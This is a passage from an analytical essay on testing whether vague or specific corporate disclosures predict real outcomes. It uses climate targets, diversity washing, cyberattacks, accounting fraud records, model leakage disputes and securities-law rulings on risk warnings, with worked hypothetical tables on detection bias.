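In *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2024) reached a more encouraging conclusion. They studied 4,921 companies and found that when managers talked more about climate on earnings calls than their companies' characteristics would predict, those companies later cut emissions. They measured how much managers talked about climate, not how vaguely, so the two studies do not contradict each other. After the Paris climate agreement, only managers' answers to questions still predicted changes in emissions.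 Their prepared remarks no longer did, presumably because by then everyone's prepared remarks mentioned the climate. In the United States, climate talk did not predict emission cuts at all.

The finding about scripts is not encouraging, because a safety framework is entirely prepared text, written with time and legal advice. The finding also suggests a score can stop working when a topic becomes fashionable, even if no rule has changed.

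### Targets that disappeared

Unlike the studies of vague commitments, Jiang, Kim and Lu checked whether companies kept their promises, in this case targets to reduce emissions by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes their results. The researchers followed 1,041 companies that had reported their targets to CDP, a nonprofit platform for environmental data. Of the companies that disclosed the outcome, 88 (about 12%) admitted missing their target.

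Another 320 companies had stopped reporting progress on their targets or had moved them to a later date. The airline Finnair, for example, had announced in 2017 that it would lower its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. Its 2020 financial statements did not mention this target but contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Jiang, Kim and Lu looked more closely at 117 of the companies with missing targets, all of which had promised to cut their absolute emissions. They found that 63% would have failed. If the same share applies to all 320, the failure rate changes considerably:

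| What happened to the 2020 target | Companies | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the outcome | about 721 | 88 |
| Target disappeared | 320 | about 202 |
| Total | 1,041 | about 290 (28%) |

The true failure rate would then be 28% rather than 12%, and the companies would have disclosed fewer than a third of the failures. A researcher who relied on the press would have found almost none, because a search of two business news databases found coverage of only three of the 88 admitted failures. Those three are about 1% of the estimated total. The 117 companies may have been unusually bad, but the rate for the other 203 would have to be very low for the overall rate to be 12%.

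The study did not score companies' text, so it can't show whether companies that write vaguely break more promises. A validation that could show this would need to keep companies whose targets had disappeared, because dropping them, as researchers often do with missing data, would remove most of the failures. It would also need a way to handle vague promises. The study included only companies whose targets had a date and an amount, which excluded any company that had only promised to "work toward a lower-carbon future", since it could not have failed.

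A target also has to match the outcome measure. Finnair's target was for emissions intensity, meaning emissions relative to activity. Suppose an airline cuts its intensity by 17%, as promised, while its traffic grows by 30%. Its total emissions rise by about 8%. In a study that uses emissions growth as the outcome, like that of Bingler and colleagues, this airline would look as if it had not followed through on its promise.

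The same three researchers found a clearer pattern in a separate paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), which covers 2,417 announcements of new targets. After a company announced a target, its emissions per unit of revenue tended to fall, and the significant reductions were concentrated among companies whose disclosures were more credible. The researchers based credibility on whether an outside firm had checked the company's emissions data, how many years of data the company had published, and its climate score from the ratings company MSCI, rather than on the wording of the promise.

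This match may arise partly because MSCI's climate score takes carbon emissions into account. The average reduction was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with similar ones that had announced no target. Still, it seems plausible that outside checks and a long record are a better guide to whether a promise will be kept than its wording is. A vagueness score for safety frameworks should at least predict better than these simple alternatives before anyone relies on it.

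The share price would have been a misleading measure of credibility here. Prices fell by an average of 0.235% around the announcements, and fell further when the company was more credible, because investors expected it to spend the money.

### Diversity talk and actual staffing

Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Washing*, compared how much US companies wrote about diversity in their SEC filings with the gender and racial diversity of their employees. They searched the filings for terms such as "unconscious bias", covering nearly all US public corporations from 2008 through 2021, according to Mondaq's *Diversity washing is the new greenwashing*. They call companies that discussed diversity more than their staffing would justify "diversity washers".

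This test differs from the others because the score already includes companies' staffing. The gap between what companies say about diversity and whom they employ therefore can't validate the score. Validation requires a separate outcome, and Baker and colleagues show that diversity washers were more likely to incur discrimination violations and had more negative news about how they treated their employees.

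The washers still received better scores from environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters and attracted more money from ESG-focused investors. Professional raters, who are supposed to see through this kind of talk, appear to have rewarded it. A new text score that agrees with ESG ratings may therefore repeat the raters' mistake, and the agreement is not good evidence that the score is valid if both depend on the same text.

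A company that talks about diversity more than its staffing reflects has not always broken a promise. It may have just realized that its workforce is too uniform and started talking about diversity before its hiring could change the numbers. Baker and colleagues' results on discrimination make this a poor explanation for such companies as a group, but it could well be right for some of them.

### What a record of behavior needs

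Emissions and staffing work as outcome measures because someone counts them whether or not the company has made a promise about them. Researchers can therefore compare a company that promised to cut emissions with its competitors, including those that promised nothing. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether a 10% cut came from the company's efforts to keep its promise or from a recession that lowered its competitors' emissions too.

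The figures are less independent than they look because companies calculate most of their own emissions. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites evidence that misstatement is pervasive among US public companies. The data that Bingler and colleagues used also include estimates for companies that did not report. If companies that write vaguely also count carelessly, errors in the outcome will be correlated with the score, and the measured relationship between the two could be too strong or too weak. Outside audits reduce this problem, but they cover only what the company has asked the auditor to check.

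Researchers also need permission to link the record to the documents. Jiang, Kim and Lu could not name the companies whose targets had disappeared, because their data agreement with CDP forbade it. To score those companies' reports for vagueness and test whether companies with vaguer reports had dropped more targets, another researcher would have to obtain the data again.

Comparable units may be the hardest condition to meet outside climate research. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same at an airline and a cement works, but no common unit measures an AI developer's promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are sufficient. A researcher can still judge whether the developer kept the promise, but then the outcome, like the disclosure score, is a judgment that readers may reasonably dispute.

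### When a disclosure changes the outcome

A company that writes a detailed warning has presumably thought about the danger and may then act to prevent it. If it succeeds, the warning looks like a false alarm. This is a problem for every study that treats later trouble as a sign that a warning was good.

An invented example shows how serious it can be. Suppose that 100 companies are exposed to hackers and have a 20% chance of an attack, while 100 others have a 5% chance. Of the exposed companies, 80 publish a detailed warning, as do 20 of the others. The expected number of attacks depends on what the exposed companies do after warning:

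| | Attacks among the 100 companies that warned | Attacks among the 100 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings change nothing | 17 | 8 |
| Exposed companies that warn also halve their risk | 9 | 8 |

The warnings are equally accurate in both rows. They are more useful in the second, where they accompany precautions that prevent eight attacks. But the difference between the two groups nearly disappears in that row, so a researcher who saw only the attacks would conclude that the warnings were boilerplate. If the exposed companies cut their risk a little more, detailed warnings would seem to make companies safer than average.

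There are signs of this in real data. Florackis and colleagues found that companies with high cybersecurity scores were more likely to have bought insurance against attacks. Insurance does not keep hackers out, but a company that buys it has probably taken other precautions. If so, the 92.7% figure understates how much the text revealed about the companies' original exposure.

One remedy is to look for events that the company could do little to prevent. In December 2020 SolarWinds, a US software company, disclosed that hackers had attacked it and, through it, many of its customers. A customer's own defenses had no bearing on whether the hackers got into SolarWinds. Florackis and colleagues found that companies with higher scores before the attack were more likely to be SolarWinds customers. This test avoids much of the problem, but its result depends on who buys this kind of software. Large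 companies with complicated computer systems presumably buy more of it, and they also have more to write about hacking.

For promises, the objection is partly a reason to make them, since a public target is supposed to change what the company does. If companies with precise targets cut their emissions more, the score has predictive validity, whether because the precise wording put pressure on managers or because managers who already meant to act were more willing to be precise.

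The difference matters to a regulator considering whether to require precise promises, because the requirement will help only if the wording itself has some effect. Jiang, Kim and Lu's results on executive pay give some reason to doubt that it does. Among companies whose share prices fell when they announced a target, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals went on to reduce their emissions intensity significantly. Those executives might have cut emissions under a vaguer target too.

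## Enforcement actions and restatements as the test

When a company is found to have published false accounts, there is usually a public record. Researchers who study whether a company's text can reveal false accounts rely mostly on two kinds of record. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has published. An Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release (enforcement release) is a notice that the SEC issues during or after an investigation into alleged accounting or auditing misconduct. Both have an advantage over share prices, because someone has examined the accounts and concluded that they were wrong.

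### How a case reaches the record

A company restates its accounts when it or its auditor finds a mistake in accounts it has already published. It tells investors to stop relying on the old figures and publishes corrected ones. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) reports that only about 2% of the entries in Audit Analytics, the most widely used database of restatements, led to fraud charges. Researchers studying deliberate misreporting therefore look for restatements that mention fraud or irregularities, or that came with an outside investigation.

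The SEC has a limited budget, so it picks cases with strong evidence. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) explain in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* that the company has often already restated its earnings or been accused by journalists, analysts or an insider. They went through 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one quarterly or annual report. Researchers can be fairly confident that these companies misreported, although the companies typically neither admit nor deny the SEC's allegations.

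A case can last years. Karpoff and colleagues traced 1,099 SEC cases by hand and found an average of 9.5 public announcements per case, including news reports, restatements, lawsuits and settlements. The SEC issued its release on Delphi, a car parts maker, in 2006 for accounts that went back to 2000.

### Detecting misreporting from what a report discusses

The usual benchmark for detecting misreporting is the "F-score" developed by Dechow and colleagues. It combines figures such as growth in unpaid customer bills, growth in inventory, and the share of assets that are neither cash nor property and equipment, and it uses no text. More than half of the misstating companies scored above 1.4, compared with 20% of public companies in general.

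Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020), in *What Are You Saying?*, asked whether the subjects companies discuss in their annual reports add anything to such figures. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, to sort the vocabulary of five years of annual reports into 31 topics, such as income growth or credit agreements. They then calculated how much of each report went to each topic, adjusted for industry, and estimated which topics were more or less common in misreported accounts. They used those estimates to rank the sixth year's reports. The first ranking used 1994–1998 to predict 1999. They then moved the window forward a year and repeated the procedure.

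They tested the rankings against enforcement releases, restatements that looked deliberate, and amended annual reports that mentioned fraud or an investigation. The AUC, the chance that a misreported filing ranks above another one, was as follows:

| Information used | Enforcement releases | Restatements | Amended reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial figures (an expanded F-score) | 0.708 | 0.597 | 0.589 |
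| Topics | 0.680 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Financial figures and topics | 0.742 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Financial figures, topics and writing style | 0.752 | 0.635 | 0.670 |

Topics alone detected enforcement releases and restatements about as well as the financial figures did, and the combination did better than either. For enforcement releases, Brown and colleagues say that adding topics to the other information improved detection among the riskiest 5% of reports by 59%. That figure averages the yearly results, so a year with ten cases has as much weight as a year with sixty. Counted across all years, the misreported filings caught rose from 70 to 96 out of 419, an improvement of 37%.

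The topics are harder to interpret. Misreporting companies tended to write more about mergers and share issues and less about credit agreements and environmental risks. But the main topic on income growth, which predicted enforcement releases in ten of the twelve years, was inconsistent. More discussion of it went with more misreporting in six of those ten years and with less in the other four.

The model ranked the report Enron filed in 1999 as riskier than 93% of that year's reports, partly because Enron wrote more about rising income than 98% of its industry. It ranked Enron's next report as riskier still. The biggest contributor was again the discussion of rising income, although Enron now wrote less about it than nearly all its competitors. Brown and colleagues suggest that executives were drawing attention away from manipulated earnings. They may be right, but a measure that can treat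 both unusually long and unusually short discussion of a topic as a warning sign can't also measure disclosure quality.

### Which of these studies test disclosure quality

A study can detect fraud from text without testing a disclosure-quality score. The topic model, like the cybersecurity score, was built from known cases rather than from an idea of what makes text good.

Hoberg and Lewis (2017), in *Do fraudulent firms produce abnormal disclosure?*, studied the section of the annual report in which managers explain the year's results. Compared with similar companies, those that the SEC later charged gave fewer details about where their performance came from and wrote more about its positive aspects. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, they also gave fewer figures about their results and wrote less about liquidity problems.

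These differences resemble what a specificity score measures, which suggests that misreporting companies should score low. In the research on cyberattacks, however, the companies that were attacked had written longer and more precise passages. The findings are compatible because a company exposed to hackers has reason to describe the danger, while a company inventing revenue has reason not to explain it. A researcher who combined misreporting and cyberattacks into one outcome might find no relationship. Hoberg and Lewis also started from the known cases and then described their text, so their work is better evidence of what a score should measure than of whether any existing score works.

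Readability is a more direct test, because researchers commonly use it to measure disclosure quality and its formulas do not depend on fraud data. Brown and colleagues report averages for the Fog index, which rises with long sentences and long words. Reports that companies later restated were slightly easier to read than others, while reports they later amended because of irregularities were harder to read. Reports covered by enforcement releases showed no clear difference. These averages do not control for other factors, but a good score should not change direction depending on which record of misconduct the researcher uses.

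Ryans (2021), in *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters*, studied letters written by SEC staff rather than text written by companies. The staff review every listed company's annual report at least once every three years and send a comment letter if they want a clarification or change. In most years more than half of the reviews produce a letter, so receiving one is weak evidence of a problem by itself. Ryans trained a program on letters from 2006 and 2007, labeled by whether a restatement followed within a year, and used it to classify the 2008 letters. He repeated this every year through 2016. Restatements were about 60% more likely after the letters that the program flagged than after the others, and about 30% more likely than the average after controlling for other known predictors.

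This result shows that SEC reviewers' wording contains information about which accounts have problems. It doesn't validate a score for companies' own text. The letters could help test such a score's construct validity, though, because a vagueness score should pick out the passages that reviewers call vague. Ryans also notes that a letter may prompt managers and auditors to investigate and find a misstatement, in which case the letter has partly caused the restatement it predicts.

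### Why most flags are wrong

An AUC of 0.75 sounds respectable, but misreporting is rare. Suppose that companies file 10,000 annual reports, that 1% of them (100) contain a violation, and that an investigator can examine the 500 with the highest scores. If the scores of violators and non-violators both follow bell curves with the same spread, the results depend on the AUC as follows:

| AUC | Violations among the 500 flagged reports | Share of flags that are correct |
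|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 5 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 24 | 5% |
| 0.85 | 41 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 73 | 15% |

Even with an AUC of 0.95, far above any in these studies, six out of seven flags are wrong. With an AUC of 0.75, a stricter cut-off that flags only the top 100 reports raises the share of correct flags to just 8% and misses 92 of the 100 violations.

Real data give a similar result. Brown and colleagues' best model for enforcement releases, which had an AUC of 0.752, flagged the top 5% of 29,785 reports, or about 1,490. Of these, 96 were misreported, so roughly 6% of the flags were correct, compared with a misreporting rate of 1.4% in the whole sample.

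Whether this is good enough depends on who uses the score. A regulator that can open 500 files would much rather find 24 violations than 5. But someone who published a list of those 500 companies as having suspicious disclosure would be wrong about nearly all of them, at least according to the record.

### Late, partial and missing records

The record of enforcement actions and restatements also has serious faults. Karpoff and colleagues compared their hand-collected histories with four popular databases: two of restatements, one of shareholder lawsuits, and the SEC's enforcement releases. The first date in a database was, on average, 150 to 1,017 days after the public learned of the misconduct, depending on the database. Researchers who used those dates would underestimate the first-day fall in share price by 56% to 73%.

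For text scores, the delay can make a reaction look like a prediction, as in the pandemic warning example. In nearly three years, a company may file two or three annual reports that repeatedly mention an investigation that is already public.

Each database also covers only one type of event and misses many events of that type. Karpoff and colleagues estimate that Audit Analytics omits about 80% of the restatement announcements it should contain among cases that led to SEC action, and that the enforcement releases omit about half of the relevant SEC actions. The same company can therefore count as a violator in one study and as a non-violator in the comparison group of another. Researchers disagree even about whether Enron was ever the subject of an enforcement release. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, doubts that it was, while Brown and colleagues cite two such releases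 by number.

The record also changes with the SEC's priorities. In the data that Brown and colleagues used, enforcement releases covered 60 of the 2,936 reports for 2003 but only 10 of the 2,424 for 2010. Accounting may have improved after Congress tightened the rules in 2002, the SEC may have shifted its attention after the financial crisis, and some investigations were probably still unfinished. If disclosure scores had risen over the same years, they would have matched the fall in enforcement regardless of its cause.

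### Fraud that nobody detects

The missing entries matter because there are many of them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that in normal times only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large US companies. After the Enron scandal, its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for further scandals.

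Suppose that fraud from before the scandal comes to light at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed all of it, the normal detection rate is one in three. If the scrutiny missed some fraud, the normal detection rate is lower, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound.

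The estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients had not cheated more than other auditors' clients. Earlier studies that compared them with similar companies support that assumption. I think the label may be too broad, though, because nervous new auditors may also have rejected borderline accounting that they would have accepted in a calmer year. That would make normal detection look worse than it was.

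The rate also differs between the records. Dyck and colleagues estimate it at 0.52 for misconduct of the kind that leads to enforcement releases and 0.34 for restatements that correct more than clerical errors. They also estimate that 41% of large companies misrepresent their accounts in an average year, although only about 13% later restate them.

Undetected violations distort a validation much more when violations are common. Suppose a score has a true AUC of 0.75 and undetected violators score as high as detected ones. With restatements, about a third of the apparently clean companies are undetected violators, and the measured AUC drops to 0.67. In the example with 10,000 reports, two undetected violations for each known one would lower the AUC only to about 0.745, because they make up just 2% of the apparently clean reports. About 48 of the 476 apparent false alarms would then be real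 violations. These calculations assume that detection is unrelated to the score, which would be false if a report's wording affected whether the company was caught.

### When the model has already seen the answer

A prediction test is fair only if the model has not learned from the cases it has to predict. Researchers call this problem leakage, and fraud data are prone to it because a single fraud often spans several annual reports. If a model is trained on a company's 2001 report, labeled as fraudulent, it may "predict" the same fraud in the 2003 report just by recognizing the company.

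A dispute over *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (2020), by Bao, Ke and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. Their model, which used 28 raw accounting figures and no text, flagged the top 1% of companies in each year from 2003 to 2008. It got 16 right, compared with 9 for the model of Dechow and colleagues. Bao and his co-authors knew about leakage and meant to prevent it by relabeling a fraud's training years as honest when the fraud ran through both the training and the test years.

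Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 fraud cases had two identification numbers because a year with missing data had split them. The program treated the earlier and later years of one such case, Delphi, as separate frauds, left the earlier years in the training data, and then correctly flagged Delphi in the test. When Walker restored the original identification numbers, correct flags fell from 16 to 9, or from 4.5% to 2.5% of all flags, slightly below the older model's 2.6%.

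Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* that the issue did not change their conclusions. In 2022 they published a correction that attributed the problem to a coding error, an explanation Walker disputes. Klein (2023) reports in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* that the journal later closed an inquiry without establishing misconduct.

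Gow reports that, in the corrected results, the model gets 10 flags right and the older model gets 8. The AUC fell only from 0.725 to 0.723, while a measure of accuracy among the top 1% fell by half. The AUC averages over all pairs of companies, so a handful of leaked cases at the top barely affects it, and a researcher who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Leakage can also come from dates, as when a model tested on 2003 data has been trained on an enforcement release that the SEC did not issue until 2006. Bao and his co-authors left a two-year gap between training and test data, based on how long fraud takes to come to light, but an earlier version of their paper put the average delay before the enforcement release at five years.

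The topic study has a similar weakness. For restatements and amended reports, Brown and colleagues trained their model only on cases that were public at the time. But their data on enforcement releases had no release dates, so they assumed that every case was already known. They state that no case spanned both training and test years, which is hard to reconcile with one of their examples. The SEC's action against the jeweler Zale covered its accounting from 2004 to 2009, and the model missed the 2004 report but ranked every later one in the top 3%. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could a real change in Zale's reports.

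Brown and colleagues also ran a stricter test, removing companies from the test year if the training data already marked them as misreporting. This left 134 of the 419 enforcement cases. Using topics alone placed 7 of them in the riskiest 5%, about as many as random selection would, while using the financial figures placed 23 there. Adding topics to the financial figures and writing style lowered the count from 26 to 24, although it raised the count in the riskiest 10% from 40 to 44. Brown and colleagues still conclude that topics are valuable, again relying largely on percentages averaged over years, some of which now contain only two cases. Topics did better on amended reports, where using them alone placed 52 of 518 cases in the riskiest 5%, twice as many as random selection would. For enforcement releases, much of the original success may have come from recognizing companies already marked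 as misreporting in the training data.

### What a positive result supports

If a text score passes a test without leakage, the text it flags resembles the text of companies that were caught. Dishonest or uninformative writing is only one of several possible reasons for that resemblance. Dechow and colleagues suspect that the SEC prefers cases in which the share price fell sharply, because investors' losses are easier to identify. Karpoff and colleagues cite evidence that a company's distance from an SEC office and the career interests of SEC lawyers affect which cases the agency takes up. Large companies also attract more scrutiny, and size was one of the two largest contributors to Enron's first score. Any text that reflects a company's size, location or recent losses could therefore predict enforcement.

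The SEC has also begun to use word lists and topic models to look for unusual reports. If it opens investigations because of unusual text, such text will predict enforcement even if the companies that filed it misreport no more often than others.

Former Arthur Andersen clients would make a better test sample than the usual one. They came under extra scrutiny because their auditor collapsed, regardless of what their reports said. Testing a score calculated from their reports for 1998 to 2000 would therefore use a record of misconduct that depended much less on which companies the SEC normally notices.

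## Lawsuits and rulings, and why specific statements are easier to fault

Enforcement actions and restatements mostly concern a company's accounts, but in some shareholder lawsuits a judge has to decide whether the wording of the company's warnings was good enough. US judges have tended to fault specific warnings more often than vague ones. This makes their rulings a questionable test of a disclosure score, even though the judge has heard both sides argue about the same text that the score rates. Part of the likely explanation for this tendency also applies to any test that relies on recorded violations.

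### The safe harbor for forecasts

Judges rule on warnings because of the "safe harbor", a 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts. Suppose a company forecasts sales of $500 million but achieves only $400 million, and shareholders who relied on the forecast sue. Under the U.S. Code, the company is not liable if it identified the forecast as a forward-looking statement and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. If the warnings fall short, the shareholders can win by proving that an executive knew the forecast was false. The company would much rather rely on its warnings, because if the court has to consider what executives knew, it may let the shareholders' lawyers search internal documents.

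The safe harbor covers management's plans as well as its financial projections. It applies only to private lawsuits and excludes financial statements and initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The law does not define "meaningful". An accompanying congressional report said boilerplate would not be enough, but judges have to decide in each case what counts as meaningful.

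### What judges faulted

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, tested whether judges and SEC staff assess risk disclosures in line with the official advice to be brief and specific. The figures here come from the 2018 working paper of the same title. The researchers read more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 on companies' requests to dismiss lawsuits over allegedly misleading forecasts. In 409 of them, the judge ruled explicitly on the company's warnings, accepting them in 264 cases and rejecting them in 145. With other factors held constant, the odds that the judge would dismiss the lawsuit were about 86% lower when the warnings were rejected.

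The judges' reasons were less demanding than the official advice. The most common reason for accepting warnings, cited 94 times, was that they told investors about risks that could change the results. Judges praised specific or tailored language 57 times and cited sheer length 30 times. One judge accepted Motorola's risk factors partly because they extended "beyond eight pages". In 47 cases the judge gave no clear explanation. When judges rejected warnings, they complained most often that the company had left out an important risk (51 times), a complaint a company can protect itself against by writing broadly. They complained of vague or boilerplate language 35 times.

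To test this statistically, Cazier and his co-authors measured three features of the risk factors section separately:

- Length is the number of words.
- Non-specificity is the reverse of the specificity score that Hope and colleagues used, so it rises as names, amounts and dates become rarer.
- Standardized language is the share of words in sentences that rely on three-word phrases common in the same industry. In the average section, this share was about 55%.

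They compared the first two with the figures for the company's most similar competitor. Earlier researchers had used both non-specificity and standardized language to measure "boilerplate", but the two measures had a correlation of only 0.22.

The statistical test covered 144 lawsuits filed since 2006 and roughly 240 annual reports. Judges were less likely to reject longer sections and less specific ones. A section at the third quartile for non-specificity had about twelve fewer concrete items per thousand words than one at the first quartile, and its probability of rejection was 13.7 percentage points lower. The same difference in quartile for length, which more than doubles a section's length relative to its competitor's, lowered the probability by 7.6 points. Standardized language had no clear relationship with the rulings.

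These estimates are less precise than their decimal places make them look, though their direction seems more dependable. They come from a model that also controls for the topics in each section. Cazier and colleagues leave those controls out of their other models because so many variables can fit chance patterns in a small sample. With the controls, the estimated odds of rejection are about 85% lower for the less specific section. They are about 43% lower in a simpler model where non-specificity is the only measure of the text. One ruling can also count several times, because a lawsuit that covers several years brings several annual reports into the sample.

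When the researchers split the specificity score into its parts, they found that names of people, places and organizations mainly accounted for the result. In the research on share prices, numbers and dates mattered, and the relationship with names was unclear. If both findings hold up, a company could add figures to tell investors more without making a judge much more likely to fault its warnings.

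### What SEC staff queried

The second sample had about 33,000 annual reports, of which about 5% drew an SEC comment letter about risk factors. Reports at the third quartile for standardized language were about half a percentage point less likely to draw a letter than reports at the first quartile, a difference of roughly a tenth of the base rate. Length made no difference. Non-specific sections also seemed slightly less likely to draw a letter, but this relationship disappeared once the model included standardized language.

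The letters contain no evidence that SEC staff like boilerplate. In a random sample of 200 letters, the most common request, made 84 times, was for more specific information about something the company had already disclosed. Staff asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only seven times. Cazier and colleagues suggest that reviewers choose which sections to question by comparing them with others in the same industry, because each SEC office specializes in certain industries. A section similar to others in its industry would then not stand out, even if it contained little information. Phrases common across the whole economy made no difference to the chance of a letter, which supports this explanation.

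Companies appear to learn from these reactions. In the published version, Cazier and colleagues found that when a judge accepts a company's risk factors, other companies in the industry borrow the language more often, and that rulings lead them to lengthen their own sections. A director at one of the big four accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters that it can use to estimate how likely a client's text is to draw a letter. Rulings and letters therefore help produce the boilerplate that a researcher might want to test against them.

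The researchers do not claim that vague wording causes the favorable rulings, since the vaguer sections may have been better in ways they did not measure. Their sample of rulings also includes only companies that shareholders had sued. But one reason to expect the pattern is that a judge asks whether a warning covered what went wrong, and "our sales could fall for many reasons" covers more than "we could lose Volvo". A broad warning can deserve a favorable ruling even if it tells investors very little.

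### Generic warnings in court

In 2021 The Gap required its Old Navy stores to stock every women's item in every size. Stores ran short of medium sizes and had to sell surplus plus sizes at steep discounts. Shareholders complained that the company had meanwhile kept repeating a generic warning that it might misjudge demand and have to discount its stock. An appeals court ruled in May 2026 that this was not fraud, according to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Complaint Challenging Company’s Risk Disclosures* (2026). The court reasoned that the warning described a risk common to all clothing retailers, and that no reasonable investor would have taken it to mean that The Gap was not discounting at the time.

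The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which Credit Suisse had told investors it had "no reason to believe" that a risk would materialize even though, according to the shareholders, it knew this was almost certain. Credit Suisse's statement was definite enough that it could be false, whereas The Gap's warning included so little about its current business that the bad news could not contradict it.

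Even without this asymmetry, rulings against risk factors would be rare. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes a federal court that said in 2024 that decisions upholding fraud claims based on the text of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon". Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that companies have asked the SEC for new safe harbors, while the New York City Comptroller's Office told the agency that "liability drives reliability". If the SEC grants the safe harbors, lawsuits and rulings against risk factors could become rarer even if the text doesn't improve.

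### Facts, opinions and the chance of a lawsuit

Only some companies face a lawsuit, and wording may affect which ones. For *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, Badawi and Baker (2026) labeled several hundred sentences from annual reports by hand as fact, opinion or neither, and used them to train a language model to do the same. They define a fact as a statement that someone could verify, and an opinion as a statement about a state of mind. They also count sentences with "may" or "could" as opinions, because courts generally do not let shareholders sue over them. On sentences set aside for testing, the model scored about 0.9 out of 1 for both facts and opinions on a measure that penalizes misses and false alarms.

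The share of factual sentences and the specificity score measure different things. The memory-chip maker SanDisk wrote in 2010 that its new products had sometimes been introduced with more design and production errors than its established ones. The model classified this sentence as a fact, although it contains no name, amount or date. The statement can be proved wrong, which is what matters in a lawsuit.

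Badawi and Baker applied the model to 17,276 annual reports from 2007 to 2021. Over that period, the average risk factors section grew from about 4,500 words to about 16,000, while the share of factual sentences fell from 56% to 48%. The researchers then related each company's year-to-year change in that share to later returns and lawsuits. The comparison allows for each company's own average and for each year's average, so a permanent difference between companies, or an event that affected all of them in one year, cannot explain the results. An increase of one standard deviation in the yearly change was associated with the following:

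| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Abnormal return, from the day before filing to 10 trading days after | +0.22 percentage points |
| Abnormal return, from the day before filing to 20 trading days after | +0.37 percentage points |
| Chance of a shareholder lawsuit within one year | +0.3 percentage points |
| Chance of a shareholder lawsuit within two years | +0.5 percentage points |

The one-year lawsuit estimate is of borderline significance, but the two-year estimate is significant at the 1% level. Whether half a percentage point is a lot depends on how often shareholders sue. If they sued 5% of companies over two years, an increase of that size would raise the risk by a tenth.

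This design cannot rule out events that both change the wording and provoke the lawsuit. Suppose a flood stops production at a company's main factory. The company replaces "floods may interrupt production" with "a flood interrupted production in March", so the report's factual share rises, and shareholders sue over the losses. They might have sued regardless of the wording. The positive returns are some evidence against this explanation, because companies in trouble usually lose value. But investors may have learned about the flood long before the company filed its report.

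A change in the law provided a second test. The safe harbor excludes IPOs, and a company is liable for a false statement in its IPO documents even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. Before 2015, however, investors suing over an opinion in the Second and Ninth Circuits, the regions with the most listed companies, had to prove that the opinion was false and that the company did not believe it. In 2015, the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision also allowed claims over opinions that contain a false fact or leave out important facts about their basis.

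Badawi and Baker compared 882 IPOs from before the *Omnicare* ruling with 1,347 from after it. Before the ruling, companies with more factual risk factors had smaller jumps in their share price on the first day of trading, a sign that investors had been less uncertain about the companies' value. Afterwards the relationship was much weaker. Changes in the mix of facts and opinions explained almost none of the shift in first-day returns. They conclude that investors paid less attention to the distinction between fact and opinion once opinions could also lead to liability. This is plausible, but the study had no sizable comparison group of IPOs unaffected by the ruling, so other changes in the IPO market may have contributed.

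For the annual reports, share prices and lawsuits lead to opposite conclusions about the same change in wording. Badawi and Baker think investors believe factual statements partly because of the lawsuits.

### Violations multiplied by detection

Badawi and Baker's data cannot show whether the companies with more factual text misled investors more often or were merely easier to sue. The same ambiguity affects any list of recorded violations. If nobody makes false accusations, then:

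recorded violation rate = actual violation rate × detection rate

A hypothetical example shows how much trouble the second factor can cause. Of 100 companies with specific documents, 10 commit a violation, and outsiders detect 60% of those violations. Of 100 companies with vague documents, 20 commit a violation, but outsiders detect only 15%.

| | Specific companies | Vague companies |
|---|---|---|
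| Actual violations | 10 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 15% |
| Recorded violations | 6 | 3 |
| Violators among companies with clean records | 4 of 94 (4%) | 17 of 97 (18%) |

The vague companies are twice as likely to commit a violation but half as likely to have one on record, because outsiders are four times as likely to detect a violation by a specific company. If outsiders detected 30% of the vague companies' violations, each group would have six on record. Below 30%, the specific companies have the worse record even though they commit fewer violations.

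Suppose a researcher tests a score that only distinguishes vague documents from specific ones. Its AUC would be 0.60 against the actual violations, counting ties as half, but 0.41 against the recorded ones, so the score would seem to work backwards. A larger sample would make the researcher more confident in this wrong conclusion. With 10,000 companies in each group, the record would show 600 violations by companies with specific documents and 300 by companies with vague ones.

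In the bottom row of the table, a clean record is much better evidence of good conduct when a company's statements are specific than when they are vague. If a researcher labels every company with no recorded violation as honest, most of the wrong labels will therefore go to companies that make vague statements.

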